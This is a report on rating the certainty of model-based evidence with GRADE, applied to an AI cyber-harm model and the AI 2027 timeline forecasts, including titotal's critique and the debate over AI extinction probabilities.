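The AI in the "October 2025" results was already partly out of date when the study appeared. For Cybench, the researchers used a recent result, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the tasks it attempted. In May 2024, a leading AI had solved only 12.5%. For BountyBench, the best result they could find was for an older AI, which they note probably made their estimate of the increase in harm too low. Developers have since released several more capable generations of AI, so the results do not describe what attackers could do in October 2026.

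Murray and colleagues designed the model with this problem in mind, since users can enter a new benchmark score and keep the experts' answers. But a score is a crude summary of what an AI can do. The AI in the BountyBench result solved five tasks, which the researchers had ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. To convert this into a single level, they added up the ranks to get 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so they treated the AI as if it could solve the 14 easiest tasks, but it had failed 12 of those and solved three that were much harder.

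The method also stops working when an AI can solve every task. A more capable AI would get the same score, so the model would predict no further increase in harm. Researchers would then need a harder benchmark and new expert estimates for it.

The figures for crime without AI go out of date as well. In a survey that Murray and colleagues cite, the average ransom payment across companies of all sizes fell from $2 million to $1 million in one year. Some gangs have stopped encrypting data and now only steal it, so they fit the scenario poorly. Newer data would solve these problems, but as more criminals use AI, it gets harder to estimate from new data how much harm they would do without it.

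GRADE raters can treat old inputs as indirect evidence because the inputs describe a different period from the one the decision concerns. A rating of this model therefore needs a date, and raters should review it when a much more capable AI appears. An old drug trial, by contrast, may still be a good guide because the drug has not changed.

### A fuller Bayesian network

Jackson and colleagues propose using a different structure, a *Bayesian network*, to estimate cyber risk. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables with arrows showing which ones influence others, together with probabilities for each influence. Given new evidence about one variable, the network updates the probabilities of the rest.

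The SaferAI model is already a limited Bayesian network. It can calculate the chance that a whole attack succeeds, but Murray and colleagues note that it cannot calculate some relationships between steps, such as the chance that one step succeeds given that another has. Jackson and colleagues want a network that can be used to infer the likely causes of a bad outcome, identify which defence would reduce risk most, and be updated with new test results and incident reports.

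In the earlier five-step example, a network could include a variable for the quality of a company's security, with arrows to all five steps. It would give the correct average of 16.4% without relying on experts to remember every earlier success. If an attacker completed the first step at a particular company, the network would raise the chance that the company is poorly defended from 50% to 80%, and the chance that the whole attack succeeds from 16.4% to 32.8%.

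Someone still has to supply the 11 probabilities in this small network, one for the share of poorly defended companies and two for each step. If the share is 20% instead of 50%, the average chance of success falls from 16.4% to 6.6%. A realistic network needs far more probabilities. A variable with four possible values that depends on three others, also with four values each, requires 192 separate probabilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) also identifies supplying the probabilities as a limit on the use of such networks.

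Jackson and colleagues suggest combining expert estimates with whatever data exist, and giving more weight to more confident experts. In experiments by Bojke and colleagues, participants were overconfident when their information was poor, so weighting experts by their performance on seed questions would be safer where suitable questions exist.

They also point out that researchers have used Bayesian networks in other fields with few data, including ecology and shipping. In one ecological study, experts supplied the probabilities where there were no field data. Such examples show that a network can produce an answer from judgement alone, but not that the answer is accurate. Jackson and colleagues recognise the need for testing. One check they suggest is to give a network the data available before a known attack and see whether it would have predicted the attack. This would test the network's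 validity, but showing that the probabilities were right would take many attacks, including failed ones.

Murray and colleagues accept that there may not be enough data to fill a complex network, and that collecting more could be slow and expensive. A better structure would reduce a GRADE rater's concerns about the model's credibility, but it would not raise the limit that the inputs place on certainty. Raising that limit would take better evidence on what AI adds, such as trials that compare attackers' success with and without AI. Murray and colleagues consider such trials costly and sometimes impossible, since nobody could run a realistic one on state espionage. Trials can also test only existing AI, so estimates for more capable AI would still depend on judgement.

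## Simulations of when AI will automate its own development

The cyber model depends on expert judgement about how much AI helps criminals. Models of when AI will take over its own development also depend on judgement, and they require assumptions about how progress will speed up or slow down over several years. The best-known examples accompany *AI 2027*, a story published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In the story, a leading company has an AI that can do all its programming by March 2027, and superintelligence follows within the year.

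*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when such a "superhuman coder" would arrive. It defines this as an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast, and cheaply enough for the company to run 30 copies for every human engineer. The forecast assumes no large catastrophe, no major supply disruption and no slowdown imposed by governments or by the companies themselves.

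### From task lengths to a date

The simpler of their two models starts from the *80% time horizon* of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was 15 minutes. An AI's 80% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes 80% of the time. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures this by giving AIs programming tasks that it has also timed people on.

The table shows Lifland's inputs and their basis.

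| Input | Central value | 80% range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting time horizon | 15 minutes | None | METR's measurement |
| Time for the horizon to double | 4.5 months | 2.5 to 9 months | Judgement between measured trends of 2.5 to 7 months |
| Shape of the curve | 45% accelerating, 45% constant doubling time, 10% slowing | None | Judgement |
| Time horizon required | 10 years | 1 month to 1,200 years | Judgement |
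| Extra time to become cheap and fast | 4 months | 0.5 to 30 months | Price trends, adjusted by judgement |
| Speed-up of software research by a superhuman coder | 8.5 times | 2.5 to 40 times | Judgement |
| Lead of companies' internal AI over public AI | 1.2 months | 0.25 to 6 months | Judgement |

Ten years of work is 20,000 hours, or 80,000 times the starting horizon, which takes about 16.3 doublings. At 4.5 months each, they take 73 months. On the accelerating curve, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so the time for *n* doublings is:

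months = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1

On that basis, 16.3 doublings take only 37 months. The model then adds the time needed to make the AI cheap and fast and subtracts the companies' internal lead.

The last step accounts for AI helping to develop better AI. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that half of AI progress comes from better software and half from more computing power, and that AI speeds up only the software half. The speed-up grows from about 1.1 times at the start to 8.5 times when the superhuman coder arrives. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), under Lifland's central values the coder arrives in September 2028 with a constant doubling time and in January 2027 with the accelerating curve. AI's help roughly halves the wait in both cases.

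The choice of curve also determines how much the other judgements matter. Jurkovic thought a horizon of 1.5 months would be enough, about an eightieth of Lifland's figure. With a constant doubling time, the difference between their figures moves the forecast date by 28 months, before counting any help from AI. On the accelerating curve, it moves the date by less than eight months, because the later doublings are quicker.

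The second model estimates when AI will match the best human experts on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. It then adds the time AI would need to handle longer tasks and to close six further gaps between such tests and real work, such as working without automatic feedback or in very large codebases. Lifland's central guesses for these six gaps total 24.5 months, while those of two professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch total 62 months. Lifland still gives this model more weight because it includes each gap explicitly.

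### How the date has moved

The table follows Lifland's medians, which are the dates he thought the milestone was equally likely to come before or after.

| Published | Forecast | Median | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder, time horizon model | August 2027 | October 2025 to 2039 |
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder, RE-Bench model | December 2028 | December 2025 to after 2050 |
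| May 2025 | Superhuman coder, time horizon model | February 2029 | April 2026 to 2052 |
| May 2025 | Superhuman coder, RE-Bench model | March 2030 | February 2026 to 2095 |
| December 2025 | Superhuman coder, time horizon model with corrections | November 2029 | Not given |
| December 2025 | Automated coder, new model | Late 2030 | Not given |
| December 2025 | Automated coder, after his own adjustments | Mid-2032 | Mid-2027 to 2085 |
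| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2030 | Not given |

In December 2025 the milestone changed from a superhuman coder to an *automated coder*. An automated coder can replace a company's whole programming staff but need not be 30 times as fast, so it should arrive first. The later dates in the table therefore understate how far the forecast had moved by December.

The new model still relies on METR's trend, but it ties the time horizon to *effective compute* (computing power combined with software efficiency) instead of directly to calendar time. Software progress now depends on computing power for experiments as well as on labour, and it gets harder as researchers use up the easier ideas. Two later stages of the model estimate how quickly AI would learn to choose good experiments and then reach superintelligence, but they do not affect the estimated date of the automated coder.

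With central values and accelerating horizons, the new model predicts a superhuman coder five years later than the first model did, but little of that delay came from new data. AI Futures Project attributes about two of the years to a smaller effect from AI assistance with research, one to slower growth in staff and computing power, and one to the need for computing power to run experiments. The remaining year comes from revised estimates of other inputs, with only 0.6 years of it due to time horizons growing more slowly than expected.

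AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder in the opposite direction, from late 2029 to mid-2028. AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) reports that Lifland's also moved, from early 2032 (slightly earlier than his December figure) to mid-2030.

New evidence was a larger part of this change. gentic.news' *AI-2027 Authors Accelerate AGI Timelines, Citing Rapid Progress in Agentic Coding* quotes the forecasters as saying that AI agents had improved at programming faster than expected over the previous three to five months, and that METR's trend had continued at a rapid pace.

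But one author also cut the time horizon he required of an automated coder from three years to one. This removes about 1.6 doublings, or seven months at 4.5 months per doubling, and less if doublings are getting faster. Recent experience with AI may have prompted the cut, but no measurement shows what horizon an automated coder needs. In December, Kokotajlo had written that he did not know whether a horizon of one month would be enough or 100 years would be needed.

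In August 2026, the AI Futures Project published another update, which added ways to forecast when coding will be automated, using AI companies' revenue and "uplift" (how much AI speeds up programmers' work). Kokotajlo had said in December that he would rather extrapolate uplift than time horizons if he had the data.

### titotal's critique and the reply

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, June 2025), a computational physicist writing under the pseudonym titotal examined the code as well as the published description. titotal objected most strongly to the accelerating curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, even an infinite number of doublings takes only 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite before the end of 2028, whatever its starting length and whatever horizon the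 superhuman coder needs.

A Reddit user demonstrated this effect by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. An AI with that horizon could do nothing useful, yet the simulation still gave mid-2026 as the most likely time for a superhuman coder and 2035 as the median.

In its December 2025 *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, AI Futures Project argues that anyone who lowers the starting horizon must also lengthen the first doubling time, because the ease of a doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. By that reasoning, an AI with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would need about 16 years for its first doubling. This is a fair answer to the nanosecond test, which changed only one of two linked inputs.

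In the first model, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, with no uncertainty about that figure, and the reply doesn't justify it. Before counting any help from AI, the 16.3 doublings take 51 months if each takes 5% less time than the last, 37 months at 10% and 28 months at 15%. Lifland added uncertainty about this figure in May 2025.

titotal also found little reason to expect this kind of acceleration. One argument was that the gap between public and internal AI had shrunk, but titotal pointed out that this would make recent progress look faster than it was. The authors withdrew the argument. Another was that going from one-month to two-month tasks is easier than going from one-day to two-day tasks. titotal doubted this, partly because there are far fewer worked examples of long projects for an AI to learn from.

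The authors now think they should have given acceleration more than 45%. Their main argument is that an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has, by definition, an infinite time horizon, which a curve with a constant doubling time never reaches. They also argue that long projects use the same skills repeatedly, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that acquires those skills could improve at tasks of many lengths at once.

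This is a reasonable case that the curve will eventually bend upwards if such an AI is possible, but it doesn't show when. Lifland's intuition is that strong acceleration starts somewhere between tasks that take weeks and tasks that take months. When he compared the difficulty of different doublings without checking what his answers implied, he got a speed-up per doubling of about 7% for tasks of hours to weeks and about 30% for tasks of weeks to years. This suggests that the single rate of 10% was too high for short tasks and too low for long ones. The authors tried other formulas but found none that was better and comparably simple.

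Running the model backwards revealed a plain error. The published code had software research going at about 0.6 times normal speed in 2022, as if AI had been slowing researchers down. The authors had meant to interpolate the extra speed (0.1 at the start and 7.5 at the end), but the code interpolated the whole multiplier. Halfway to a superhuman coder, it gave 3.06 times normal speed instead of the intended 1.87. Fixing this moved the median back by nine months.

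The corrected accelerating curve also fits METR's past data better, though the authors say this is largely luck because they had not tested it before publication. The curve with a constant doubling time fits the earliest points worse than before, but the authors give those points less weight because METR measured them with a different set of tasks.

titotal made a related complaint about the RE-Bench model. Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted a curve to past scores after assuming the highest score AI could reach, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen by judgement. A reader could easily take those dates for the result of the fit. The authors defend adjusting such a fit by judgement, but have made clearer that they did so.

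They paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each, and made the corrections along with a few changes of their own. These revisions moved the time horizon model's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. They also added a warning that the forecast relies heavily on intuitive judgement.

titotal objects to people basing life decisions on a model with so little empirical support. The authors reply that people cannot avoid such decisions, since anyone choosing whether to spend years at law school is already assuming something about AI. They also argue that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. GRADE allows for both positions, since even a very low rating doesn't rule out using a model.

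### Two curves that fit the same past

titotal's most useful exercise was to fit two curves to METR's data. One has the accelerating shape from *AI 2027*, without the extra help from AI, and the other speeds up more gently. With *t* in years from early 2025, they are:

accelerating curve = 9.5 minutes × (1 − 0.217*t*)^(−7.92)

gentler curve = 9.5 minutes × 2^(2.17*t* + 0.1*t*²)

The table gives the time horizon on each curve in human working time, with 2,000 hours to a year.

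| Time | Accelerating curve | Gentler curve |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years before the start | 1.7 seconds | 1.7 seconds |
| 2 years before | 33 seconds | 37 seconds |
| Start | 9.5 minutes | 9.5 minutes |
| 1 year after | 66 minutes | 46 minutes |
| 2 years after | 14.5 hours | 4.2 hours |
| 3 years after | 4 months | 27 hours |
| 4 years after | 800 years | 5 weeks |

The curves are almost identical over the period that METR had measured. Four years later, an AI on the first curve has an 80% chance of completing a task that would take a person 800 years. On the second curve, that task length, called the time horizon, is about five weeks. After 4.6 years, the horizon becomes infinite on the first curve and is about four months on the second.

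titotal then drew six curves that someone could defend by choosing which data points to trust. They reach Jurkovic's required horizon of 1.5 months at dates from mid-2026 to 2031, except for one that levels off and never reaches it. METR's own trend, with a constant doubling time, gets there in 2031 and reaches Lifland's ten years in 2035. titotal doesn't claim that the six are equally likely. The authors say they agree with this part of the critique and like it.

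### What grading the 2025 predictions tests

The AI Futures Project has also graded the predictions that *AI 2027* made for 2025, and it revised the grading in July 2026. The grading compares the story's pace with actual events. If progress in 2025 was slower than in the story, readers have a reason to expect the story's later events to be delayed too.

A year of results is a weak test of the model's structure. One year after the start, the two fitted curves differ by only 20 minutes, and METR's measurements have wide error bars. The results could easily agree with both curves, so they could not show whether the horizon is heading for infinity.

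The story's pace also differs from the model's. The graph of time horizons that the AI Futures Project published with *AI 2027* did not come from the simulation, and a coding error distorted it. It showed longer horizons in 2025 than the model's central path did, so real progress could have fallen behind the graph while keeping up with the model.

Later data should separate the curves more clearly, if someone can collect it. Longer tasks cost METR much more to build, and it costs much more to time people doing them. Kokotajlo worried in December 2025 that METR would have more or less given up measuring time horizons by 2027, when the difference between the curves should start to show.

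### An illustrative rating of the automated-coder date

Nobody appears to have published a GRADE rating of either timeline model. The rating below is original and applies the 2021 guidance by Brozek and colleagues to the April 2026 dates.

Suppose a government needs until the end of 2030 to set up oversight of AI that develops itself, and would pay for an emergency programme only if an automated coder will probably arrive before then. Kokotajlo's median of mid-2028 and Lifland's of mid-2030 would both justify the programme, but Lifland's is only about six months before the end of 2030.

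The ideal target model would estimate how much AI speeds up the real work of a leading AI company, and would include computing power, staff, data and experiments. It would allow progress to accelerate, stay steady or level off, and would have correctly predicted results that its makers had not used to build it.

The most serious concern is the credibility of the model's structure. In December 2025, Kokotajlo replaced the accelerating curve with a constant doubling time and kept his other inputs the same. This delayed the automated coder's arrival by five years, to 2034. When he also used the recent doubling time of about four months, it arrived in 2030. The choice of curve can therefore reverse the government's decision, and past data cannot show which curve is right.

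The wide range of simulated dates doesn't solve this problem. In April 2025, the time horizon model's 80% range spanned about 13 years, which includes every median Lifland has published since. But half of its runs produced a superhuman coder by August 2027, and the new model gives only a 9% chance of one by then. All the original runs shared the same coding error and the same unnoticed assumption that software research never gets harder, so sampling more input values would not have corrected either mistake.

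The first model included some uncertainty about structure, since each run drew one of three curves, but it covered only those three. On the slowing curve, where each doubling takes 10% longer than the last, the horizon still reaches ten years after about 14 years, even without any help from AI. None of the curves levels off for good, so no number of runs could show what happens if progress stalls. The percentages given to the three curves were also judgements rather than measurements, although they were counted as inputs.

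Lifland tries to allow for such gaps outside the model. In December, he moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because of unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. The adjustment is sensible, but nobody can check whether 18 months is the right amount. It also means that a rater must say whether they are rating the model's date or the forecaster's adjusted one.

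Even if the model's structure were sound, the evidence for its inputs would keep the certainty very low. The required time horizon is a guess about a kind of AI that does not exist, made by forecasters with no track record on similar questions. When the doubling time is constant, the predicted date is highly sensitive to the required time horizon, so the input limit applies. A rater who gives weight to Kokotajlo's earlier forecasts, which Kokotajlo himself considers fairly successful, could argue for low rather than very low certainty.

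Indirectness is harder to handle because Lifland already corrected for it in one of the inputs. He thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of six months on a company's real work. He raised this to ten years on METR's tasks, partly because those tasks have clearer goals and better feedback than real work. A rater who lowers the certainty because METR's tasks differ from real programming should not also mark down the required horizon for the same reason.

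Other models could make the date more certain if they used different data and assumptions. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says one of its researchers has published a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, but agreement between two models with much the same structure would add little certainty. Extrapolating revenue is a more independent method. In December, the AI Futures Project calculated that the leading AI companies' revenue would reach $100 trillion a year around the end of 2031 if it kept growing 4.1 times a year. This extrapolation also relies on a trend continuing far beyond its past range, and nobody knows what level of revenue would correspond to an automated coder.

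Overall, the evidence that an automated coder will probably arrive before the end of 2030 has very low certainty. The evidence is stronger for a government that would act on a 10% chance of arrival by then. In December, Lifland gave a 10% chance of an automated coder by mid-2027, so that date could slip by more than three years without changing the government's decision. A rater might reasonably rate the certainty for this lower threshold as low rather than very low, although the forecast and the model are the same.

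### Why the story needs its own assessment

None of these ratings applies to the story in *AI 2027*, in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. When the story came out, its authors considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their medians were later (2028 for Kokotajlo and 2030 for Lifland). The most likely year can come well before the median when the remaining probability is spread over many later years, as it was here. Rating the model's median would therefore do little to show how certain the story's date is.

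The story also includes many details that the timeline model doesn't estimate, such as the size of one company's lead and how governments respond. Each added detail makes the whole story less likely. If ten independent details each had an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten were right would be only 11%. By December 2025, Kokotajlo no longer expected any company to have such a large lead, though he still expected much the same sequence of events, a year or two later than in the story.

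The authors used a separate model for the rise to superintelligence after the coder arrives, and its output would need its own rating. The story's political events did not come from any model. The authors compare their story to a military war game, which can prepare people for a crisis without predicting its course. A fair test of that use would be whether readers plan better after reading the story.

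## What the cases share and where they disagree

The table compares the models in the earlier cases by the evidence behind them and the ratings they received. The ratings of the two AI models are illustrations made for this report, not published GRADE ratings.

| Case | Source of critical inputs | Evidence for the structure | Outcome data for validation | Starting level | Final rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
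| Breast screening intervals | Registries and treatment trials | Several models, many from one consortium | Two studies, both of yearly against three-yearly screening | Low | Very low |
| Quarantine | Early COVID-19 data, SARS and assumptions | Established theory of how infections spread | Studies with no comparison group | High | Low, or very low for two findings |
| Contact tracing | Assumed speed, reach and compliance | Established theory of how infections spread | Observational studies, rated very low | High | High for the claim that tracing *could* work |
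| Shorter isolation | Test results, plus two uncertain rates | One multiplication, checked with a second model | None | Moderate | Very low for hospitalisations, moderate for length of stay |
| Global burden of pain conditions | Surveys, many from other countries | Raters could not fully assess it | Some local surveys, already used as inputs | High | Low or very low |
| Physical activity campaigns | Short studies and assumptions | Assumes that effects last at least a year | A few follow-up studies, none showing a lasting effect | None (five scores) | Low or very low |
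| Asthma monitors | Expert judgement | Decision tree | None on how long errors last | None | No rating |
| AI and cyber harm (illustrative) | Expert judgement about what AI adds | Chain of attack steps, untested for attacks with AI | None linking test scores to attacks | Very low or low, from the inputs | Very low, or low for a second rater |
| Date of an automated coder (illustrative) | A measured trend and forecasters' judgement | Several curves fit the same past | None yet | Very low, from the inputs | Very low |

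Raters started at very different levels of certainty because Brozek and colleagues set no starting level for models, but most ended with a rating of low or very low. The exceptions were claims about contact tracing and the average stay in isolation, which require less of the model.

In most of the health models, at least some critical inputs came from measurements. The AI models depend more heavily on judgements, such as how much AI helps a criminal or how long a task an automated coder must be able to complete. The structures of the AI models are also supported by less evidence. Epidemiologists have watched many epidemics grow and shrink, so a transmission model has some support even when the virus is new, whereas nobody has yet watched AI take over its own development.

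### Whether a weak input should cap the rating

Suppose a panel of experts puts the annual risk of some disaster between 0.1% and 10%. A government would pay for protection if the risk were above 0.01%, which is a tenth of the experts' lowest value. But nobody has tested the panel's accuracy, so a rater rates the certainty of this input as very low. The input limit may then keep the output at very low too, although every value the experts consider plausible supports paying for protection.

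Whether the limit applies depends on how the rater defines sensitivity. The estimated risk varies a hundredfold, which could trigger the limit, but no value in that range would reverse the decision. If sensitivity means that the decision would change, a guess could be exempt from the limit just because it is far from the threshold.

A probabilistic sensitivity analysis would instead carry the input's uncertainty through the model, and almost every run would put the risk above 0.01%. The cap may count imprecision twice. It also doesn't account for how far the estimated risk is from the threshold, so the rating is the same whether the threshold is 0.01% or 0.9%.

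Capping the certainty of a model's output at the certainty of its inputs can also be too lenient. If a model multiplies three inputs of moderate certainty and each is twice as high as it should be, the output is eight times too high. The cap stays at moderate however many such inputs the model contains. A sensitivity analysis would at least show the range of outputs widening as uncertain inputs are added.

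The best argument for the cap is that the experts' range may be wrong. The next table shows the chance that the true risk is below the government's threshold under different assumptions about the panel. The calculation uses 0.1% to 10% as a 90% range and a bell-shaped distribution on a logarithmic scale.

| | Such ranges contain the truth 90% of the time | Such ranges contain the truth 50% of the time |
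|---|---|---|
| The central estimate needs no correction | 0.05% | 9% |
| The central estimate is ten times too high | 5% | 25% |

The experts' answers are the same in all four cells, but the chance that the risk is below the threshold rises from 0.05% to 25%. A sensitivity analysis that accepts the panel's distribution as given would report only the 0.05%. But even in the worst cell, the risk has a 75% chance of being above the threshold, which may be enough for a government to act.

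To carry uncertainty through a model, modellers must also know which inputs rise and fall together. The number of pairs to consider grows quickly, from 10 with five inputs to 45 with ten. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, most current risk models treat their inputs as independent, which is rarely justified. But adding the links can introduce new inputs that are so uncertain that including them doesn't help.

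The resulting distribution is also easy to misread. The invented panel's distribution has a median of 1% but an average of over 2.5%, because a few very high values raise the average. In the contest essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates gave a best estimate of about 1.6% for catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but similarly warned that averages mislead when uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude.

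A rater can avoid part of the dispute by rating the weaker claim that the risk is above 0.01% instead of the claim that it is about 1%. GRADE allows this, and the width of the range is then no longer a reason to lower the rating. But this answers a different question, and the doubts about bias remain. If the organisers recruited only people who work on preventing the disaster, all the estimates could be too high, including the lowest.

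Brozek and colleagues define certainty for decision makers as confidence that an estimate is adequate for a decision, and for systematic reviewers as confidence that the estimate is correct. A wide margin can justify a higher rating under the definition for decision makers, but it does not show that 1% is correct.

A sensible compromise is to apply the input limit by default, but let a rater lift it by showing how large an error in the input would reverse the decision and why an error that large is unlikely. In the invented case, the central estimate would have to be more than 100 times too high. If similar panels had often been wrong by a factor of 10 but never by 100, the rater could defend a higher rating. Without such a record, the rating should stay at very low.

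### Checking a model before the event has happened

Insurers can compare a flood model's predictions with records of floods, but no such records exist for a catastrophe that has never happened, and waiting for them would defeat the model's purpose. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* draws on a workshop where 22 experts discussed this problem. Murray and Jackson, who led the two AI risk proposals that the paper compares, co-wrote it. The participants did not agree on a standard of validation, but they suggested several partial checks.

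One option is to test parts of the model. Researchers could give novice hackers an AI, compare their success rate with that of a group without one, and check the difference against the model's estimate before adding the new data to the model. Smaller effects require larger trials. In the SaferAI ransomware scenario, the most likely value for the chance of breaking in is 60% without AI and 66% with the AI of October 2025. A trial would need about 1,000 independent attempts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. About 30 in each group would be enough to detect a rise to 90%.

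Small trials could therefore reveal large errors but not confirm the modest gains that much of the model's result depends on. They also would not test other parts of the model, such as how many more criminals AI would attract, so even a good trial might not raise the input limit.

The participants also proposed using sensitivity analysis to measure a model's internal quality. Modellers can, for example, calculate Shapley values, which show how much each input contributes to a result. If the same inputs remain the most important when different experts supply the estimates, the model is at least coherent.

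Coherence is a weak test, because a model's results can be stable for a bad reason. Critics said this of the first *AI 2027* timeline model after the nanosecond test. A rater can use sensitivity analysis to find which inputs to examine, but should not count a stable result as evidence that the model is right.

A more practical proposal is to record each assumption, the evidence for it and how confident the modellers are in it. They could then check incident databases, reports on criminal groups and logs of how people use AI for signs that an assumption no longer holds. The participants broadly agreed that important new evidence, such as a much more capable AI or a new kind of attack, should trigger an update, and that updating on a fixed schedule is not enough on its own. The record would help a GRADE rater notice when old inputs have become indirect evidence. It would not reveal an assumption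 that was wrong from the start unless new data contradicted it.

The participants expected the field to need several models. Comparing them can show which structural assumptions affect the results most. Two models may also disagree about annual damage in dollars but rank three defences in the same order, which could be enough for someone who can afford only one defence. As with the breast screening models, this agreement is weaker evidence if the models share assumptions.

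Weather forecasters combine models by giving more weight to those with greater predictive skill, a method called Bayesian model averaging. They can measure that skill because they can soon compare forecasts with the actual weather. Without outcomes to check against, modellers of AI catastrophes would have to choose the weights by judgement, so the average would partly reflect their existing opinions. Using language models as extra experts creates another problem, because the models estimating the risk would closely resemble the systems being assessed.

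### Whether extinction probabilities can guide policy

These checks have the least evidence to draw on when the outcome is human extinction. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that governments should not base policy on estimates of that risk. It says a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and it examines three ways a forecaster could supply one.

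Forecasters of extinction caused by AI have no comparable past cases to use, whereas car insurers can use accidents involving similar drivers. Forecasters also lack a theory of how AI and its governance will develop that is similar to the one for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, and physics indicates how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe.

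That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a months-long tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, the middle half of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, with a median of 3%. The middle half of the superforecasters, people with a strong record of forecasting, ranged from close to zero to 1%, with a median of 0.38%. If a government's threshold were 0.2%, it could disregard the width of the AI experts' range, which is entirely above the threshold, but not the width of the superforecasters' range, which extends below it.

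Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a good track record cannot reveal whether a forecaster habitually overestimates rare events. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability. The first reports it exactly, while the second never gives a forecast below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take around 100 million forecasts to show reliably, with a standard scoring rule, that the first is better.

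This figure overstates the problem because the two forecasters answer different questions, and only about one question in a hundred concerns an event rare enough to distinguish them. A rough calculation suggests that about 100,000 questions would be enough if both forecasters answered the same ones. A test made up only of rare events would need far fewer. If someone gives 500 independent events a 1% chance each, about five should happen, and the chance that none do is below 1%. Overestimates can therefore be detected, but the stronger objection is that nobody can supply 500 past events that resemble extinction from AI.

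Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI will change the world, and many forecasters belong to communities that worry about extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor give little attention to reasons the estimates might be too low, because they place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions.

The podcast Doom Debates, in *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), dismissed the essay as a basic misunderstanding of Bayesian epistemology. In that tradition, a probability is how strongly someone believes something given their evidence, so it doesn't require a set of similar past events. But Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events. They object to using these particular probabilities in public policy, and a general defence of personal probabilities does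 not answer that objection.

A better reply is that governments cannot avoid taking a view of the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe restrictions on AI development as unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. In a comment below the essay, a reader pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would do good even if the risk were negligible, and the reader asked whether policies should not also do good if the risk were high. Leaving out the number does not settle this, because "negligible" is also an estimate, though a vaguer one.

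Another reader raised a problem that would remain even if the forecasts were accurate. Suppose people would certainly divert any large asteroid. The chance of extinction from an asteroid would then be close to zero, but people would still need to divert asteroids. A forecast of extinction from AI likewise includes some assumption about precautions, but a government needs to know how much a particular precaution would reduce the risk. In GRADE terms, the forecast is indirect evidence for that decision.

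The essay's argument applies less strongly to the two AI models in the table. The cyber model starts from crimes that happen every year, although what AI adds is still a matter of judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor also see a role for forecasting AI milestones, because forecasters can build a track record on them, but they warn about vague or undemanding definitions. On the forecasting site Metaculus, more than 1,300 people together gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. The question defined parity by exam results, so Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little for policy. An automated coder is closer to real work, but its arrival would be harder to verify.

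### How good a model has to be

In 2018, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published V&V 40, a standard for judging models of medical devices. V&V stands for verification (checking that the software solves its equations correctly) and validation. Users first define the *context of use*, meaning the question the model will help answer and its role in answering it. They then assess how much the model will influence the decision and the consequences if the model is wrong. CMAC's *Stage 3*, guidance from a British centre for research on medicines manufacturing, uses the same two considerations to decide how credible a model must be and how much testing it needs.

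A company might model blood flow through a heart pump to predict whether the pump will damage blood cells. If the company also tests the pump in a laboratory, the tests may catch a wrong prediction, so the model has limited influence. If the model replaces the tests, an error could reach patients. The same model, with the same evidence, could be good enough to use alongside the tests but not to replace them. CMAC's *Stage 7* describes credibility as dependent on context and calls for more development or validation if a model falls short. The company could also give the model a smaller role.

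The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adopted a risk-informed approach in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023). According to MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions*, the guidance recommends how manufacturers should use V&V 40. The guidance covers models based on physics or known mechanisms and excludes standalone AI models. The cyber and timeline models are neither AI systems nor based on physics, so the guidance applies to them only by analogy.

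Brozek and colleagues, by contrast, do not vary a model's credibility with the stakes, although the stakes can still affect an output's rating through the decision threshold. GRADE also has no measure of the model's influence on the decision, so an output rated low keeps that rating whether the panel has no other evidence or ten good trials. The US Preventive Services Task Force comes closer to V&V 40 with its rule that a model should not fill a gap in the evidence.

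GRADE and V&V 40 are easier to combine than their different terms suggest, because GRADE is used to rate how good the evidence is and V&V 40 to decide how good it needs to be. A panel could rate a model output as low certainty and still decide that this is enough to support a cheap measure that is easy to reverse.

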